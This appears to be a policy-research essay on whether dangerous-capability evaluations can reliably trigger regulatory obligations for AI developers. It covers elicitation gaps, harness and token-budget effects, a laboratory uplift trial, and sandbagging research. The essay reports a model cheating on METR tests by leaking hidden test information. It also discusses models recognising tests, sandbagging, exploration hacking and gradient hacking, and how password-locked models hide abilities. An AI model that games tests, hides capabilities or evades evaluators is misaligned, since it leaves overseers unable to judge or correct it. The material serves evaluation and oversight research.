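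Barnett and Thiergart are more optimistic about misuse by people. To assess that risk, evaluators only need to be better than attackers at finding what the model can do, and they can have advantages such as access to a version without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart think this is possible in principle, though they doubt that current evaluations achieve it. They see no equivalent solution for a model that acts on its own, because it might use abilities that no evaluator found, or hide them during the test. An understanding requirement is meant largely for the danger from models acting on their own, so it would depend on capability tests where they are least reliable.

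A trigger does not require certainty, which the argument shows a test cannot give. If skilled evaluators try hard to get a model to do simple tasks and it still fails, it is much less likely to be capable of difficult ones. That inference becomes weaker as models approach the dangerous level, since a small improvement in method might then turn failure into success. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can show the latest point at which someone must act. If an obligation takes years to meet, starting work on it at that point is too late.

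The developers accept part of this. OpenAI treats any single measurement as a lower bound, and commits to allowing for the uncertainty and reassessing its tests as methods improve. Google DeepMind plans to test more often, or to change its alert thresholds, if progress becomes too fast for its safety buffer. It also doesn't expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into using its models for AI research than it does itself, so it can look at how much its own research has sped up as well as at test scores. This is a good approach for AI research, but the company's own work provides no comparable evidence about biological attacks.

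### One model, three readings

A trigger also needs a score that does not depend on arbitrary choices. On 26 June, METR (2026) published three different time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from the same set of tests. The model had cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method instead of solving the task. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

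| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

If a stricter tier began at 40 hours, a normal working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below the threshold on the first estimate and above it on the other two.

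Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can underestimate the model, which might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with days of skilled work when it only found the answer, although a regulator may also care about the ability to find and exploit such bugs. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR also believes that the wording of instructions affects how often a model cheats, so different instructions might have changed all three figures.

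A regulator could choose one treatment in advance, which would stop a developer from picking the most convenient figure afterwards but would not make the figure accurate. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement of what the model can do.

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores from OpenAI, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The conclusion is reasonable, but this approach would miss a model that departed from the trend, and much of the evidence came from the company under assessment. OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal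 oversight.

### The ceiling of the test

Two of the three estimates also exceed 16 hours, and METR said in May that it considers time horizons above that length unreliable with its current tasks. The longest tasks take people about a day, so a much higher figure is an extrapolation from tasks the model has mostly completed. Even the lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol has a confidence interval that extends to 40 hours.

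A time-horizon trigger can therefore work only if its threshold is well below 16 hours. If an understanding requirement applied once a model could do a month of skilled work, or about 160 hours, METR's present tasks could not show when a model had reached that level. They could show that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, was far below it, but they cannot show this for models near the ceiling.

Longer tasks would raise the ceiling, but preparing them takes a lot of work. Evaluators need to know how long each task takes a skilled person, and the most direct way to find out is to have people do it. Having three people each complete 50 tasks of 40 hours would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. By the time the new tasks were ready, models might have reached the new ceiling too.

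### When a realistic test is too noisy

The most direct way to find out whether AI helps novices in a laboratory is to give it to some of them and compare them with the rest. Hong and colleagues did this in the summer of 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

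The participants worked without guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus.

Four people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a ratio of 0.79 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13, about 2.6 times the rate, for a statistically significant benefit at the 5% level on the study's test. A regulator might well consider a doubling of the success rate serious, but the trial would probably have missed it.

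The other results suggest some benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the internet group, though this difference could also be chance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% range, 0.74 to 2.62, runs from a success rate about a quarter lower with AI to one more than two and a half times as high.

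The trial shows that a very large benefit on a typical task is unlikely, at least for novices using mid-2025 models, even though models were already outperforming experts on written tests. The transcripts partly explain this result. Participants got useful instructions for growing cells, but the models often gave them the wrong DNA sequences and materials. High scores on written tests are therefore poor evidence that a model poses a danger that depends on practical laboratory work.

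But as a trigger, such a trial would be slow as well as imprecise. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by then developers had released newer models. A larger trial would be more precise but take more people and money, and a developer could hardly repeat it for every release.

### Scores without an argument

A score never shows by itself that a model is below the threshold, so the developer has to explain why the score supports that conclusion. Critics have complained that companies rarely do this in their reports. In its report on o3, a reasoning model released in 2025, OpenAI gave results for four biology tests. The model matched or beat human experts on three, and OpenAI wrote that scores on the fourth were close to the maximum. OpenAI concluded that its models were only on the verge of giving novices meaningful help, but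 it did not explain how it reached that conclusion or what results would have led to a different one.

The other two companies did little better. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind published scores on six multiple-choice tests about dangerous weapons but gave no human scores for comparison. Anthropic reported many results for Claude Sonnet 4 and listed cut-offs for many of the tests, but mostly didn't explain what the cut-offs meant or which tests had determined its conclusion. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique, adds that OpenAI's framework contains almost nothing about the tests.

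The companies may still have been right about their models. The trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that a model can beat experts on written tests without making novices much more successful in the laboratory. But that evidence came later, and OpenAI's report on o3 contained no such argument, so readers could not tell whether the company's judgement was sound or merely convenient.

Anthropic replies that the science is too young for it to specify in detail which tests it will rely on. Its policy instead requires it to explain its reasoning about each threat in its risk reports and discuss whether it thinks it has crossed the relevant thresholds. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree about what counts as a good assessment, and would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasons for releasing a model, though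 it may redact or summarise them.

These replies justify some flexibility, since a cut-off that seems sensible today may mean little once most models pass it. But a company could still state before each round of testing which results would change its mind, and publish its reasons if it later departed from that statement. The code of practice under the EU AI Act already requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and California requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. Setting the threshold in advance would be especially valuable for an understanding requirement, because a developer would have so much to gain from interpreting its scores leniently.

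## Tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability

A model can score below its real ability without deliberately underperforming, because evaluators may get less out of it than later users will. Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability, for example with better prompts, tools, more computation or fine-tuning. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model can do and what it does in the test.

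Random errors raise some scores and lower others, so evaluators can reduce their effect by testing more. Poor elicitation nearly always lowers scores, and repeating the same test only makes the low estimate more precise. Poor elicitation therefore leads to missed triggers far more often than to false alarms.

### Refusals and poor prompts

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a model that refuses a test question usually fails it, so the score partly measures how well the model was trained to refuse. Users can often get around refusals with clever prompts or by fine-tuning the model, so the score understates what they could obtain. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues found in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) that Google had reported dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 1.5 only for the version with safeguards. Yet Google's cloud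 service let customers fine-tune the model on any data, which made the safeguards easy to remove.

To keep refusals from hiding a model's ability, evaluators can test a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to comply with every request. They still have to check that it does. Meta said it ran some of its cybersecurity tests without guardrails, but the models refused some requests anyway. Evaluators can count the refusals and check that the helpful-only version does at least as well as the refusing version on harmless tasks. Bowen and colleagues found that outside evaluators mostly tested the refusing versions, possibly because they had no access to any others.

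Poor prompts lower scores too. Standard techniques for drawing out a model's ability include chain-of-thought prompting, in which the evaluator asks the model to reason step by step before it answers, and best-of-N sampling, in which the evaluator collects N answers and keeps the best. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as these. It judged it unlikely that the evaluations had substantially understated the models' abilities, and said it was now tracking such gaps systematically.

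Anthropic may well have been right, since a modest improvement wouldn't bring a model up to the threshold if it was far below it. But its public account doesn't give scores both with and without the missing techniques, so outsiders can't check. Anthropic could have measured the effect by rerunning some of the tests, without any new training.

METR's (2024) guidelines for catching such failures recommend that evaluators use the best-performing version of a model if several exist. Evaluators should also examine the model's failures and separate "spurious" bottlenecks, which they could easily fix, from "real" ones, which have no obvious fix. Only the real ones are good evidence that the model lacks the ability.

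### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

A model's score also depends on the harness, the software that connects it to a test. The harness presents the task, carries out the model's actions and controls how much of its earlier work the model can see. In September 2026 ARC Prize, which makes the ARC-AGI benchmarks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

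The harnesses differed in what information Astra could carry forward. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, this was limited to the notes Astra wrote. The Provider Adapter used features OpenAI had designed for its own models. It preserved Astra's private reasoning from one request to the next and used compaction, which replaces the older parts of a long session with a summary.

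OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI retained its private reasoning between moves and turned on compaction. Without these settings, Sol lost its reasoning after every move and had to work out the game afresh. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, it could also no longer see its oldest moves. With both settings on, Sol produced about a sixth as much text.

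More reasoning did not make up for the weaker harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness at the highest reasoning effort, but at least 96.7% with the Provider Adapter at every effort setting, including no reasoning. Its best run with the Provider Adapter was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

A trigger should normally use the higher figure, because it is meant to reflect what a model can do in use. OpenAI uses both features in its own products and offers them to outside developers, so 99.9% is closer to what users would get. If a stricter tier began at 80%, Astra would fall outside it when tested with the Standard harness. The Standard harness is still useful for comparing different developers' models on equal terms, which a regulator would need to do if it set its threshold relative to the most advanced model.

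A regulator has to use the same harness for every model it compares. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, which produced Sol's score, Astra scored 62.7%. A regulator that improves its harness between two models has to retest the older model, or it will mistake better testing for a jump in ability.

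Missing tools cause a similar problem. When ARC Prize let Astra run code in a third harness, the model built its own maze solvers and planners, and wrote small software libraries for some games. ARC Prize notes that these results measure the model and its tools together. A trigger should measure both together if the people who might misuse the model would have the same tools.

OpenAI investigated the harness because Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 was puzzling. ARC-AGI-3 does not test a dangerous capability, and OpenAI had good reason to want a high score on it. A developer has less reason to question a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities.

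### Small budgets and few attempts

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens a model can use on each task, to keep costs down. If the model is still making progress when it reaches the limit, the attempt counts as a failure, and nobody learns whether the model would have succeeded with more tokens.

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that success on hacking tasks rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling, so on the same trend 100 million tokens would bring it to about 35%. In AISI's own tests, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million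 tokens.

A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter for a trigger. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the number of tokens a model needs for a task grows almost in proportion to the time a skilled person needs. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. For the most advanced models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated time horizon on hacking tasks, at an 80% success rate, from about 2 hours to about 14.

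Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so tests with a small token budget understate the improvement between generations. The Decoder reports that the time horizon doubles every 67 to 91 days when AISI tests with 2.5 million tokens, but every 40 to 50 days with 50 million.

The difference would greatly change a developer's forecast of when an understanding requirement will apply. Suppose the requirement begins at a time horizon of 160 hours, or a month of skilled work. Models would reach it in about 16 months if they started from 2 hours and doubled every 79 days, but in about five months if they started from 14 hours and doubled every 45 days. A developer that relied on the cheaper tests would therefore expect to have 11 more months for its research, though both forecasts extend far beyond anything AISI measured.

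The effect varies by subject. Another AISI study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), reports tests of six models on five benchmarks outside hacking. The researchers raised the budget well above the usual one and let the models submit answers repeatedly. The table gives the average gains in percentage points. The last two columns overlap, so they can't be added.

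| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
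| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The gains from larger budgets varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems. The two software benchmarks gained little, partly because evaluators already use large budgets for them. HealthBench also gained little, even though evaluators use a small budget for it. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit. If so, small budgets are most likely to distort triggers for hacking and automated AI research.

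Allowing a model only one attempt also lowers its score. An attacker who needs a single working exploit can keep trying, and a model that succeeds in 5% of independent attempts has a 46% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts and a 92% chance in 50.

Evaluators can also overestimate the danger when they allow repeated attempts. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was correct, and in half of the runs they told the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with this feedback but only 9.3 without it. The feedback is realistic for hacking, since an attacker can usually see whether an exploit has worked. It is less realistic for a novice in a laboratory, who may be unable to tell which of ten suggested protocols is correct. When testing for the laboratory threat, evaluators should score the answer the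 novice would choose.

### Too little time

Evaluators need time to find good prompts, fix the harness and examine failed attempts. If they are rushed, they leave more problems unfixed and underestimate the model's ability. METR hopes a small team experienced in such evaluations can complete its elicitation procedure within a month, but warns that finding and correcting a model's failures can take a lot of work.

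Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and said the delay had let its teams get better at drawing out the model's abilities. It then extended the interval between evaluations to six months to avoid rushed work. The longer interval should make each test better, but it also gives a model more time to gain abilities before the next test.

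### When evaluators can stand in for attackers

A trigger needs some standard for how much elicitation is enough. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, proposes one that relies on a red team, a group of testers who play the people who might misuse the model. The red team must be at least as dangerous as those people, so it needs at least as much labour and skill, and access to the same methods. If it can't get a harmful result from the model, the real attackers probably can't either, as long as the model and its surroundings stay the same.

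Redwood gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors that stands in for lone-wolf terrorists. The team probably outnumbers the lone-wolf terrorists who might use the model, and each member is likely to be more skilled than they are.

Many tests with small budgets would not meet this standard. When AISI allowed 50 million tokens per hacking attempt, each attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, which a lone attacker could easily afford. Evaluators who stop at 2.5 million tokens are therefore using a smaller budget than the attacker would have.

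The standard also depends on identifying the right attackers. A hundred contractors may be more capable than isolated terrorists but not than a state's intelligence service. For automated AI research, the relevant comparison is with the developer's own researchers. The comparison covers only what people can get a model to do, and Redwood deals separately with models that might deliberately underperform.

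Redwood also acknowledges that researchers everywhere keep finding better ways to use models, and that a developer probably cannot assemble a red team to match "the entirety of the ML research community". It says the developer can forecast these improvements and repeat the tests as methods advance. The red team can read the same published research as the attackers, so at each test it only has to outmatch them, not the researchers who invented the methods. If a later test reveals a dangerous ability, the developer can respond.

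Repeated testing is a reasonable answer for a model that stays on the developer's servers. But once someone has published or stolen the model's parameters, the developer cannot take them back, so it has to get the forecast right beforehand. Repeated testing also helps less with an understanding requirement, which takes a long time to meet, so the developer would again have to rely on the forecast.

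AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* suggests that intensive elicitation could give a low-cost indication of future capabilities. Ordinary users may later be able to achieve what skilled evaluators can achieve today with an expensive method, once computation is cheaper.

### Rules on elicitation effort

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains a standard much like Redwood's. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign the code must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation for the tests in a full risk assessment. They must match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model, and the tools and software they expect people to use with it. If ARC-AGI-3 were one of these tests, the requirement to match expected tools and software would suggest using the Provider Adapter's features.

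The code also requires that evaluators have enough computation for long and repeated runs, and engineering support to find the bugs and refusals that lower scores. Where appropriate, they should have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. The code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most tests, which is close to METR's month.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that signing the code is voluntary. The code also exempts the lighter tests that developers run at intervals throughout a model's life. Developers use the results to decide whether to assess the model more thoroughly, so a light test with poor elicitation could lead them to skip a better one. The code still requires a full assessment before release.

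Developers differ greatly in what they disclose about elicitation. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight developers had reported about one model each. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described several techniques, including tools and repeated attempts. OpenAI allowed 12 attempts at some hacking tasks, and Google DeepMind allowed between 10 and 50. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud reported nothing about elicitation. They may have done more than they disclosed, but a regulator could not tell from their reports.

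Listing elicitation techniques does not show that the elicitation was sufficient. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 50% on this point. The developer listed prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tools, but did not explain why these would match what attackers might do. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulators should require developers to state and defend such assumptions, including that elicitation was adequate. They add that developers cannot yet justify many of these assumptions well.

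Developers can at least measure whether a larger token budget would have raised the score. McFadyen and colleagues calculate how fast it is still rising when the test ends:

growth per tenfold increase in tokens = (score at full budget − score at half budget) ÷ log₁₀ 2

They call the remaining growth weak if the last doubling of the budget added less than 0.3 percentage points. On AISI's set of short hacking tasks, all ten models they examined were still gaining more than that at 50 million tokens. AISI is now trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking when extra computation stops letting a model solve harder tasks.

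A rule could use this check to stop developers from citing a score as evidence that a model is below a threshold while the score is still rising as the token budget grows. The check would detect budgets that are too small, but not a poor harness or a missing tool, which can keep a score low however many tokens the model has.

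## Models that hide what they can do

Larger budgets, better tools and more time can reduce poor elicitation, but they may not work against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse on a test than it could. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sandbagging from ordinary failure and from refusing a dangerous request. A sandbagging model has the ability and would use it in other circumstances, so it can score low on a test and still do harm after deployment.

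A model might begin to sandbag on its own because of aims it acquired during training. Developers can also make a model sandbag. Researchers do this to study the problem, and a dishonest company could do it to pass an audit. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, compare cheating on an audit in this way with Volkswagen hiding its cars' emissions.

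Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that even a careful developer might cause sandbagging by accident. Training meant to remove dangerous knowledge sometimes only hides it. Training a model to stop refusing may also teach it to give poor answers instead of refusing openly, which would be a serious flaw in the helpful-only versions that evaluators rely on.

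### What each kind of test assumes

Hubinger's four classes of evaluation, from *When can we trust model evaluations?* (July 2023), each rest on a different assumption about the model.

| Kind of test | What the evaluator does | What the evaluator assumes |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | Gives the model tasks and scores its answers | The model does not game the test |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewards the model for succeeding at the task, then tests it | The model does not avoid the actions that would earn the reward |
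| Supervised fine-tuning | Trains the model on correct examples from the same set as the test questions | The model does not interfere with its own training |
| Understanding-based | Judges how well the developer understands the model | Unknown |

Without fine-tuning, nothing penalises a wrong answer, so a model that recognises the test can give whatever answer suits its aims. Hubinger doubted that evaluators could prevent this by making tests more realistic, because some evidence is much easier to check than to fake. A cautious model could treat every situation as a test until it saw something no evaluator could produce, such as the factors of a number too large for anyone to factor.

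Reinforcement learning requires the evaluator to recognise success but not to demonstrate it. Hubinger's example is training a model, in a closed environment, to rent cloud computers and use them to train other models. This kind of training strengthens successful attempts, so if a model deliberately avoids succeeding, there is nothing to strengthen and it looks incapable. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Human demonstrations would help prevent it, but evaluators often choose reinforcement learning because they have none. Hubinger suggested starting with demonstrations of easier cases and using reinforcement learning for the harder ones. This works only if the model can't tell which cases people can demonstrate.

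With supervised fine-tuning, the evaluator supplies the correct answers, so exploration hacking can't occur. The remaining danger is that the model interferes with its training, which researchers call gradient hacking. For example, a model might commit to failing badly if it notices that its goals have changed, so that training favors keeping those goals. Hubinger thought gradient hacking would be so difficult that evaluators could trust tests based on supervised fine-tuning until models were well beyond human ability. He made an exception for models that can record their commitments in a database or edit their own parameters.

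He put only question marks beside the understanding-based tests. Under this classification, capability tests that use supervised fine-tuning are the most reliable. Many of the tests that developers use as triggers don't fine-tune the model on the task, so they depend on the model not gaming them.

### What models do without special training

A model that sandbags only in tests has to recognise them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can do this. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about whether a transcript came from a test. A model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest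 model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The study does not cover the more capable models released since.

These figures measure what models can recognise when asked, which may be more than they notice unprompted. The real transcripts came from public collections, which may differ from a company's ordinary traffic. The method also assumes that models answer honestly, but a model could sandbag on the test of whether it recognises tests. Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has checked for this.

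Some models say, unprompted, that they might be being tested. Li and colleagues cite a study by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of the runs designed to reveal scheming. Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during Claude Sonnet 4.5's training. Counting remarks probably understates how often models notice, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Models that don't reason in writing before they answer mention being tested less than 1% of the time.

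A model can notice a test without sandbagging on it, but there is some evidence that models also sandbag or consider doing so. Niyigaba and colleagues report that earlier researchers set up situations in which models deliberately underperformed without being told to. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that current leading models sometimes reason explicitly about holding back during reinforcement learning if they have enough information about their training. They did so more often when they picked up this information indirectly from their surroundings.

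Researchers set up all of these cases to see whether the behaviour would occur. None of the studies documents a released model hiding a dangerous ability in its developer's own safety tests. Taylor and colleagues think today's models probably couldn't reliably sandbag without being detected unless someone trained them to, though they say they can't give strong assurances. Because successful sandbagging would look like an ordinary low score, the lack of known cases is only moderate evidence that it isn't happening.

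### Models with a password

Evaluators have no confirmed natural cases to practise on, so researchers build models that hide an ability. Greenblatt and colleagues built password-locked models, which perform well if the prompt contains a password and otherwise perform like a weaker model. The researchers know the password, so they can measure the hidden ability. They then test how much of it they can recover without the password.

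The researchers tested this on programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions, explaining mistakes in code and a simple artificial task. For tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from. Training on one subject also tended to unlock others, even when they had locked each with a different password.

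Reinforcement learning was less dependable. It restored most of the performance on programming and on explaining mistakes, as long as the locked model already gave a reasonable number of good answers. In mathematics, the locked model imitated a very weak one and almost never got a problem right, so there were few correct answers to reward. Hubinger had feared this result from exploration hacking, though here the model was not avoiding success on purpose.

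These were small models by current standards, and most of the locks came from fine-tuning, which other researchers have found easy to undo. When Greenblatt and colleagues built the lock into small models from the start of training, unlocking them took two to four times as much data, though still not much. They also warn that an ability a model hides for its own reasons may be harder to bring out than one researchers trained it to show on command.

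A year later, *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared several ways of recovering hidden abilities. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden abilities, but only fine-tuning worked for writing code, and steering, which alters the model's internal activity while it runs, failed. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommended fine-tuning. They also built models with an extra defence on top of the password, which made the hidden abilities harder to recover.

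### The auditing games

In those experiments the researchers knew that the models were hiding something. An evaluator usually doesn't know, and has to tell a sandbagging model from a weak one. In December 2025 Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, published a blind trial of this task. One team prepared five models, two that hid abilities and three that were honest. A second team, the auditors, had to find the sandbaggers. Both sandbaggers had 70 billion parameters and imitated a model with 8 billion. Some models also had harmless quirks that made them look suspicious.

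In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but could not train the models. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table gives the probability they assigned to each model being a sandbagger.

| Model | What it really was | Without training | With training |
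|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hid abilities on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Hid abilities on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. They probably overstated their confidence, because the rules counted a sandbagger as caught only if they gave at least 90% confidence. But their written conclusion from the first phase, that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", was just as wrong.

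The auditors had relied mainly on black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a genuinely weaker model, and new prompts improved some honest models more than they improved Cedar. The auditors' expectations also misled them. Yew was a copy of the 8-billion-parameter model that the other team had made to look larger, and the auditors mistook its weakness for sandbagging. They might have done better by trusting their probes, which are simple detectors for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The probes gave strong readings on Cedar across many tasks, but the quirks also set them off in honest models.

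Training worked much better. Training on a single correct demonstration of the tested task restored both sandbaggers' full performance. The researchers established this for Oak only after the game, because the auditors had run out of time to train it on hacking tasks. Demonstrations of other tasks did not unlock Oak's hacking ability at all. This contrasts with Greenblatt and colleagues' finding that the effects of training spread easily from one subject to another, and it suggests that evaluators should train a model on the same kind of task they test.

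Training also raised some honest models' scores. Baobab gained 10 percentage points on graduate-level science questions, so the auditors continued to suspect it. Most models' scores at noughts and crosses rose to nearly 100%, because the computer opponent always played the same way and a model could copy the winning moves from the demonstration.

A rise in score after training is therefore weak evidence of sandbagging. But evaluators can apply a trigger without knowing whether a model sandbagged, because they only need an estimate of what it can do. They could get one by training every model on the task before testing it, as Taylor and colleagues recommend for now.

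The figure may be too high, though. Fine-tuning on one demonstration raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13, so much of the gain went beyond what Oak had been hiding. This would be a false alarm if the people who might misuse the model could not fine-tune it themselves.

The trial was small. It had one team of auditors, it used only tasks with clear right answers, and both sandbaggers came from the same original model. Its results show that such failures can happen, but not how often.

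### Restoring the honest state from inside

In August 2026 Le and colleagues challenged the finding that steering fails. Their method, reference-grafting, needs a few recordings of a model's internal activity, some from when it answers honestly and some from when it sandbags. The researchers find the direction in which the two sets differ on average. They then run the sandbagging model and set its activity along that direction to the honest value:

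new activity = h − (h · v)v + t\*v

Here h is the list of numbers representing the model's activity at one layer, v is the direction (with length 1), and t\* is the honest value along v. The middle term removes the model's current value along v, and the last term adds the honest one.

In one small model, the sandbagging value was −28 and the honest value 68. Accuracy stayed low until the researchers had moved the value about 61% of the way, to roughly 31, and then rose sharply. Ordinary steering may have failed because it stopped short of that point and so had almost no effect.

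The researchers tested eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They scored each method by how much of the gap between sandbagging and honest accuracy it closed. Grafting closed 94% to 101% of the gap on average, about the same as fine-tuning, without changing the models' parameters. Two to five pairs of recordings were enough to find the direction.

Grafting could be especially useful for dangerous subjects, because an evaluator might unlock a dangerous ability without writing a demonstration of it. A direction found using school science questions recovered about 90% of a model's hidden performance on questions about hazardous knowledge.

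The method still needs examples of the model answering honestly. The researchers could get them by using the password, but an evaluator facing a real sandbagger would have no such examples. When the researchers tried without the password, they recovered only about 28%. A direction taken from recordings of models instructed to underperform recovered almost nothing in models trained to underperform.

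Grafting also failed on a rebuilt version of the harder models from *The Elicitation Game*, which have an extra defence that disrupts their internal activity every time they run. Grafting made the models slightly worse, and fine-tuning recovered no more than 19% of the gap. The models still had the ability, since the password unlocked it.

Niyigaba and colleagues found another internal sign of sandbagging. They compared attention heads, the components that carry information between different parts of a text, in four models instructed either to answer correctly or to underperform. Groups of heads that normally worked together were less closely connected during sandbagging. Switching off the heads that had lost the most connections recovered some of the hidden performance and lowered accuracy under honest instructions by at most 1.25 percentage points. But this method also needs a known honest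 state for comparison.

### Whether the trigger is circular

These results bear on an argument that a capability trigger can't support an understanding requirement at all, because the reasoning would go in a circle:

1. A trigger is trustworthy only if evaluators can rule out sandbagging.
2. Ruling out sandbagging may require knowledge of how the model works inside.
3. That knowledge is what the understanding requirement was meant to make the developer acquire.

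If all of this is right, nobody can trust a low score until the developer has done the work a high score would have required.

Evaluators need to rule out sandbagging only when a model scores low, since a model that passes a difficult test honestly has shown the ability. Sandbagging doesn't affect a compute threshold, because a model cannot reduce the computation used to train it. It also matters less for models too weak to sandbag convincingly, so a tier that begins early is less vulnerable to it than one that begins late. But when an advanced model scores just below a capability threshold, evaluators need some reason to think the score is genuine.

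It is less clear that this reason has to come from inside the model. Black-box methods failed in the auditing games, but fine-tuning on a correct demonstration succeeded, and the auditors could use it without knowing how the model worked. If fine-tuning is reliable, evaluators can get a trustworthy score without first understanding the model, and the developer can explain the model afterwards.

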